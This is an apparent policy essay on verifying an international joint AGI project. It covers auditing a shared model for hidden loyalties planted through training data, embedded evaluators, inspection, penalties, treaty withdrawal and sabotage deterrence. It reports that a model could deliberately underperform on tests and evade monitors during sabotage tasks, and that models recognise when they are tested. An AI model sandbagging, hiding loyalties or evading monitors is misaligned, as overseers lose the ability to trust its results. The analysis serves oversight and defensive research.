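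These results are less discouraging for a joint project, because its auditors would start with a short list of suspects and could ask about each member in turn. If each question had an independent 3% chance of exposing a loyalty, 100 questions about one member would have a 95% chance of doing so, and covering nine members would take 900 questions. But the model might instead be loyal to a ministry, a company or one official, and its trainers could prepare it to deny any loyalty.

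Tests can also lead to false accusations. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it got the three main models to show their loyalty in 40% to 50% of its attempts. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Any test of a joint model should therefore include a comparison, such as with an earlier version of the model or with its answers to the same question about another country.

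Reviewing the data worked better than questioning the model. An AI reviewer identified planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the training data, although it made more mistakes as the examples became rarer. But 3% is about 20,000 times the proportion in the study by Souly and colleagues, so the result does not show that reviewers could find 250 documents in a frontier model's training data.

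### Separate tests on the same weights

Each member could send its own experts to test the joint model inside a trusted cluster. The teams could check a hash of the weights to confirm that they all had the same model. They could also commit to their results before seeing anyone else's, so that no government could adjust its findings to match an ally's or contradict a rival's.

One useful test is to give the model requests that differ only in the customer's nationality. Suppose the model leaves a security flaw in 1% of the programs it writes for most members, but 2% for one member. Testers would need about 2,300 programs for that member and 2,300 for another to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is practical if other software can find the flaws.

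Rare triggers are much harder to detect. If only one situation in 100,000 can trigger a loyalty, and the loyalty appears in 70% of those situations, testers would need about 430,000 random situations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would do better to test situations in which a government would gain most from sabotage, such as work on another member's military networks.

Developers and governments have already tried simpler joint tests. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes tested the model's biological, cyber and software abilities. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models. Each used its own tests and relaxed some outside safeguards for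 the other, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

Those exercises show that allies, and even commercial rivals, can test the same model and publish what they find, but the testers did not check whether the model was loyal to one of them. In a joint project, a member that had planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to report that it found none, and a rival might exaggerate an innocent difference in how the model treats members. Other teams should therefore be able to repeat any test before members rely on its result.

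### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internals could reveal a loyalty that doesn't show in its answers. Besides sparse autoencoders, researchers use probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger note that probes have detected models trained to misbehave when given a signal, but that nobody knows whether probes would work on a model trained to resist them.

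Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found this field, no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking. Members can still use these tools to decide where to look more closely, but they should not treat a scan of the internals as proof that the model is neutral.

Access during training would give auditors information they could not get from the finished model. If a suspicious behaviour is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, they can concentrate on the data used in between. With 2,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, that would narrow the search to one two-thousandth of the training run.

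Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an American AGI project report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever it scales up by a certain amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a set list. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework required tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If a project's effective compute grew a thousandfold, it would reach OpenAI's threshold about ten times, Anthropic's five and Google DeepMind's four. A joint project could use the same occasions to test whether its model favours one member. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to be able to dissent formally through a representative who protects their identity, which would help an engineer who suspected a colleague of tampering.

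### Why a clean test is not proof

A clean result should reassure members more if the tests were likely to find a hidden loyalty to one member. Suppose members think there is a 10% chance that somebody has planted one. If their tests would find it 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. If the tests would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Members have no reliable way to measure how often their tests would catch a saboteur whose methods they have not seen.

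More capable models may also be better at misleading testers. A model's chain of thought is the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor had and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

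OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which its staff told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This would be only partly reassuring in a joint project, because a saboteur might train the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

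Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, citing The Guardian, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of automated tests in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found it in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The tests differed, so the two figures do not show a trend. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, members learn little about how it will behave afterwards. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its own alignment tests.

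Testers could make tests more realistic by replaying real requests with secret details removed. They could also keep testing after release and have a second model check the joint model's most sensitive work. These precautions would help against a loyalty that the first tests missed, as long as the same saboteur had not tampered with the second model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

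The companies have since reached several arrangements, some of them with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For comparison, the table starts with an ordinary outside evaluation, which METR (2026) carried out under a confidentiality agreement. The other rows draw on Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

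| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw chain of thought and written answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI, July and August | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
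| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | Offices, company devices and internal systems, but not model architecture or customer data | Anthropic cannot veto findings; METR can publicly question redactions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and researchers, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

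METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei proposed. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, but Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and no evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

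The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The companies choose who examines them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has since called for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, among other things.

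These arrangements also mostly address a different danger from the one rival governments would face. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. Members of a joint project would also want to know whether the developer intended the model to work against them. Evaluators who depended on the developer for access, money and permission to publish would struggle to find out.

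### How Chinese rules differ

China gives its regulators legal powers that American embedded evaluators do not have. Under its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, regulators can inspect training data, data labelling and algorithms. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

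Separate, non-binding Chinese guidance lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk and recommends that developers check safety during training. Chinese regulators can demand information that an American company might withhold from METR, but they might not publish their criticism, as METR can. Neither system lets a foreign government check for hidden loyalties.

Politics makes it harder to bring the two systems together. Zhao expects Beijing to judge Amodei's proposal partly by how it would affect competition, because the proposal comes with calls to keep advanced chips from China.

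### What rivals would need to embed evaluators with each other

It would be easier to start inside the joint project than inside each country's private companies, where evaluators would see many secrets that the members had never agreed to share. Each power could place a permanent team in the project, alongside a team from a third party. The treaty would need to settle at least these points:

1. Access. The teams could examine the data, code, checkpoints and model architecture, and interview staff in private. They would use project devices that never leave the site, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.
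2. Timing. The project could not start the next stage of training or release the model until the teams had had an agreed time to test it.
3. Reporting. The host could remove a trade secret from a public report, but not hide the fact that it had done so. The third party would see the full text and say whether the redaction changed the conclusion.
4. Staff. Evaluators could not work for a competing AI developer for some years afterwards, and no government could remove another's team for an unwelcome finding.

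Members would probably argue longest over access to the architecture, since Anthropic withholds it even from METR. They could let only the third party examine the most sensitive parts, but each member would then have to trust it to recognise tampering that the member's own experts might have caught.

The two powers could first practise on a small model. The third party would plant a harmless loyalty in some copies and leave the others unaltered. Both teams would search all the copies, starting with conversations only and gradually gaining access to the data, internals and checkpoints. They would learn how often they found the loyalty at each level of access and how often they wrongly flagged an unaltered copy. If conversations alone worked badly, as in the experiments described above, both governments would have evidence from their own experts that a joint project needed deeper access.

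## What follows when cheating is suspected

A member that finds signs of tampering with the joint model, or of a hidden data centre in another country, still has to persuade the others to act. Inspections deter a government from cheating only if it expects consequences if it is caught.

### When the risk of discovery deters

Suppose that cheating gains a government G if nobody detects it and costs it L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average only while

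(1 − p)G > pL,

so inspection deters it when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 4 and L = 1, p must be above 80%. Sole control of AGI could be worth far more than that. If G were 99 and the penalty stayed the same, p would have to exceed 99%, which no inspectorate could promise. A larger penalty makes the task easier: with G = 4 and L = 16, a 20% chance of detection would be the threshold.

The formula assumes that detection always leads to the penalty. If members act on only a fraction r of the violations they detect, p × r has to exceed G/(G + L) to deter cheating. With G = 4, L = 1 and r = 50%, even perfect detection would not be enough. A project could therefore spend heavily on sensors and gain little because its members could not agree on a response.

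### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose 5% of members cheat, and an inspection raises an alarm for 90% of cheats and 10% of honest members. Of 1,000 inspections, 50 would involve a cheat, and 45 of those would raise an alarm. The other 950 would involve honest members and raise 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, would point to real cheating.

Inspectors could check again with a different method. If the second method had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of cheating to 81%, while a clean result would bring it back down to 5%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a company whose engineers use their chips inefficiently might fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

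Requiring more alarms before punishing anyone protects honest members, but it also lets more cheats escape:

| Alarms required | Chance that an accused member is cheating | Share of cheats caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32% | 90% |
| Two | 81% | 81% |
| Three | 97% | 73% |

With G = 4 and L = 1, deterrence requires members to catch more than 80% of cheats. Requiring two alarms before imposing penalties would just meet that standard, but requiring three would not. Members could partly avoid this problem by taking small, reversible steps after the first alarm and saving penalties for stronger evidence.

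### Acting on ambiguous evidence

An appendix by Baker and colleagues sets out what inspectors could do with inconclusive evidence, in rising order of severity:

1. Ask for clarification. Studies of arms control have found permanent commissions, in which experts from both sides meet regularly, helpful for this.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, company or group of employees more intensively. Inspectors might interview more people or repeat more of a training run. The extra cost also gives members a reason to keep careful records.
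3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually gives only a yes-or-no answer could reveal more, and more people could read the declarations themselves. The company's own relevant employees would go first. In the last resort, the inspectors would read its code, which would breach the usual confidentiality.
4. Demand that the suspect turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.
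5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The fourth option stops any violation on the declared machines, but it can be expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, not counting the work the owner had to postpone. If most first alarms are false, honest members would bear most of this cost. The members could agree to compensate anyone the investigation cleared, which would also discourage rivals from demanding pauses just to cause delay.

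If members penalized only violations they were at least 50% sure of, a government could commit ten small ones that each looked 32% likely and go unpunished. Partial penalties, of about a third of the full penalty for each violation, would add up over the series. They would also punish some innocent members, so the penalty should be something the others can return, such as a deposit or a share of the project's computing time.

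A suspect may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a procedural violation. Members could then respond to it without repeating the mistake American officials made about Iraq, which was to claim that a refusal to cooperate proved a secret project existed.

### From private questions to withdrawal

A joint project could respond to suspected cheating in five steps. The table takes its deadlines and voting rules from MIRI's draft agreement and MacAskill's plan, and compares them with a 100-day training run.

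| Step | Who must agree | Time needed | Share of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Nobody else; any member can ask | 5 days for an answer | 5% |
| Challenge inspection | MIRI's executive council, by consensus | 24 hours for access after approval | 1%, plus the time to reach consensus |
| Suspension of access | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No deadline | Unknown |
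| Withholding of key shares | Any four of nine founders | Immediate | None |
| Withdrawal | The withdrawing member alone | 12 months' notice | 365% |

Private questions let an honest member explain itself without public embarrassment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a suspected member to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it fully within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows twice as long for a full answer, but the draft's designers accept that even five days may be too long. A guilty member could use the time to delete evidence, so inspectors should secure copies of the relevant records before anyone questions the member.

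Under the MIRI draft, the executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious flaw. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI agreement should copy that rule. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would still protect members from harassment.

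The MIRI draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention in one respect. During the 24 hours before access, officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder for a courier to carry out a drive full of model weights. The inspected country and the country requesting the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Both would need to give that approval in advance, because the inspected country could otherwise keep rejecting names until the evidence was gone.

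Suspending access means barring the suspected member's staff from the project's machines and stopping that member from using the joint model. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could veto its own suspension, so the treaty might let the third-party inspectors order a suspension of, say, 14 days, which would end unless members voted to extend it. The suspected member should keep its own inspectors in the project during the suspension. Otherwise it would be unable to monitor the other members when it had most reason to fear them, and might withdraw.

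Withholding key shares is the fastest step because founders can do it without a vote. It keeps the suspect from unlocking a stored copy of the joint model. Refusing new chip licences would stop the running machines within a week if each licence lasted a week. But neither measure affects a model that the suspect is training on its own hidden chips.

Suppose inspectors notice a forbidden run on day 30. With five days for an answer, one for access, 14 for tests and seven for a decision, the members can act on day 57, which leaves 43 days to spare. Three weeks of argument about whether to inspect would use up about half of those 43 days. If the suspect had stolen finished weights instead, it could be running them before it acknowledged the first question.

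### North Korea's withdrawal

A state suspected of cheating can also leave the agreement. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains that Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

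North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors had found its declaration to be false. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it had to give only one more day's notice. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. An AI treaty could avoid the same dispute by requiring a country that suspends its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

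By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors and could use the spent reactor fuel they had kept under seal. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 45 months after the withdrawal, which is enough time for 13 consecutive AI training runs of 100 days. The Security Council responded with sanctions under Resolution 1718, but they did not persuade North Korea to give up its weapons.

MIRI's researchers drafted their withdrawal clause with this case in mind. It requires 12 months' notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and inspections continue throughout. During that year, the departing country must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. With only three months' notice, a country could start a secret 100-day training run on the day it gave notice and finish about ten days after leaving.

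But a government determined to build a forbidden model would be unlikely to give up its chips when it withdrew. MIRI's researchers concede that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal work. They mention stronger options, such as switches with which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping the chips in data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft includes neither of these, and either would have to be in place before any government considered leaving.

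### The Security Council and the "snapback"

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, so each can block sanctions on itself or its friends. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme, included a way around the veto.

Under the "snapback" mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a government in the deal could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". UN sanctions on Iran would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia could not block the sanctions with its own veto, as it normally could.

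The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes how the snapback of sanctions on Iran worked in practice. France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council rejected a draft resolution that would have extended sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*.

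Snapback therefore worked as its drafters intended, because no single ally of Iran could stop the sanctions from returning. It also took only a month, far less than the Council had needed with North Korea. But governments have to apply the sanctions, and Russia and China say the sanctions do not exist. Russia argues that the United States left the deal in 2018 and that the three European countries had themselves violated it, so none of them had the right to use snapback. Both powers say the old sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired.

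Bodies that monitor the sanctions still need ordinary agreement, and Russia and China have used this to obstruct them. In April 2026 they rejected all eight candidates for a panel of experts on Iran, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council, and the next day Western members pressed to revive the committee. Russia and China opposed this too (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

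A week later the two powers vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate for another year, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. Russia had done the same in March 2024, when its veto ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. In both cases the sanctions remained legally in force, but the Council lost its own independent reports on who was breaking them.

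An AI project could borrow snapback with several changes. The automatic penalty should use something members already control, such as key shares or chip licences, so that it doesn't depend on unwilling governments. The inspectors' mandate and budget should also continue automatically. The treaty would have to specify whether a member that has broken the rules may still accuse another. The mechanism should last as long as the limits it enforces.

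Automatic penalties also give each accuser more power. If any one of nine members could trigger them, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, there would be a 17% chance of at least one wrongful trigger that year. Requiring two accusers would reduce this to about 1%, but allies might still make a false accusation together.

Penalties may also fail to keep a suspect in the treaty. In October 2026, after a year of restored sanctions and seven months of war, Iran's parliament put withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on its agenda. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, later told the Fars news agency that parliament was ready to pass a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to withdraw. The foreign ministry said the leaders had made no such decision and Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member.

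### When nobody can punish the violator

Iran and North Korea are much weaker than the countries that imposed sanctions on them. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, no court or council could force it to stop. The other members would have three main ways to respond.

The other governments could resume their own programmes. This threat is credible because each government can carry it out alone and would probably want to. It may also work against a small secret project. At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 hidden H100s would need about 580 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. If the other governments had 500,000, they would need 58 days. A hidden run discovered after a year would still have about seven months to go, so they could spend four months preparing and finish first.

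The threat of resuming the race deters a government only if it prefers the agreement to an open race. Suppose it values the agreement at 5, successful cheating at 10 and a race at 3. By cheating, it would gain 5 if undetected and lose 2 if caught, so a chance of detection just over 71% would deter it. If it expected to win the race and valued that at 6, even certain detection would not deter it.

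The United States would be the hardest member to deter in this way, because it could combine its private data centres with the project's chips on its own territory. Resuming AI development would also bring back the danger the project was meant to prevent, for innocent countries as well as the guilty one. Members might limit the damage by matching the violation instead of abandoning every restriction, but they would have to know how large the violation was.

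Trade measures are less drastic. MacAskill would exclude countries that break the rules from AI-related trade, and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment could stop sending it. But a violator could still use the chips it already owns, and it would probably finish a 100-day run long before an equipment embargo hurt it. Trade measures also cost the countries that impose them, so each has a reason to leave the job to others.

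The United States has already carried out much of this threat against China by restricting both sales and remote use of advanced chips, so China has less access left to lose. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors could verify how exported chips were used, narrower controls might replace sweeping bans. China would then receive chips while it kept the rules, and further deliveries could stop if it broke them. American officials who want to preserve their country's lead would object, especially because China would keep the chips it had already received.

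### Threats of sabotage

The third response is a threat to wreck the violator's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

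Rivals would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, and then bomb the buildings. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

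They argue that the United States and China are already in this position, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. MAIM needs no treaty, Security Council vote or agreement from the violator, which is an advantage over the other responses.

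If a company saves 2,000 checkpoints during a 100-day training run and keeps safe copies, a rival that sabotages the run by deleting the model in progress sets the company back about 72 minutes. To cause a longer delay, the rival would have to damage the equipment or keep corrupting the training without being noticed. Destroying one data centre achieves much less once the company has finished the model and copied the weights.

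Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide an attack. A government that thinks its engineers made a mistake will fix the problem and carry on. To deter another training run, its rival would have to reveal the attack, which would invite retaliation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. A well-hidden project fails the first condition, so MAIM does not remove the need for inspection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the second condition, arguing that if large projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A government might also attack an honest country.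 If it acted on the first alarm in the earlier example, it would do so about two times in three.

As precautions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify the centres. Governments should also allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary consumer service. The threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspectors.

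MIRI's draft treaty includes a similar threat. If there is credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions", including hacking and air strikes, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. The member taking action must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the executive council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

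That promise would be worth little if the target had nuclear weapons. The United States would not accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas just because it had signed a clause years earlier, and China would react the same way to an American strike. Force can also leave inspectors knowing less, as it did in Iran, where they lost track of the country's enriched uranium after the 2025 attacks.

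The joint project could also be a target of MAIM. If China declined to join a coalition like the one MacAskill proposes, it might see the project as an attempt at domination and try to sabotage it. The coalition could reduce that danger by admitting Chinese inspectors anyway, but it would first have to decide what they could safely see.
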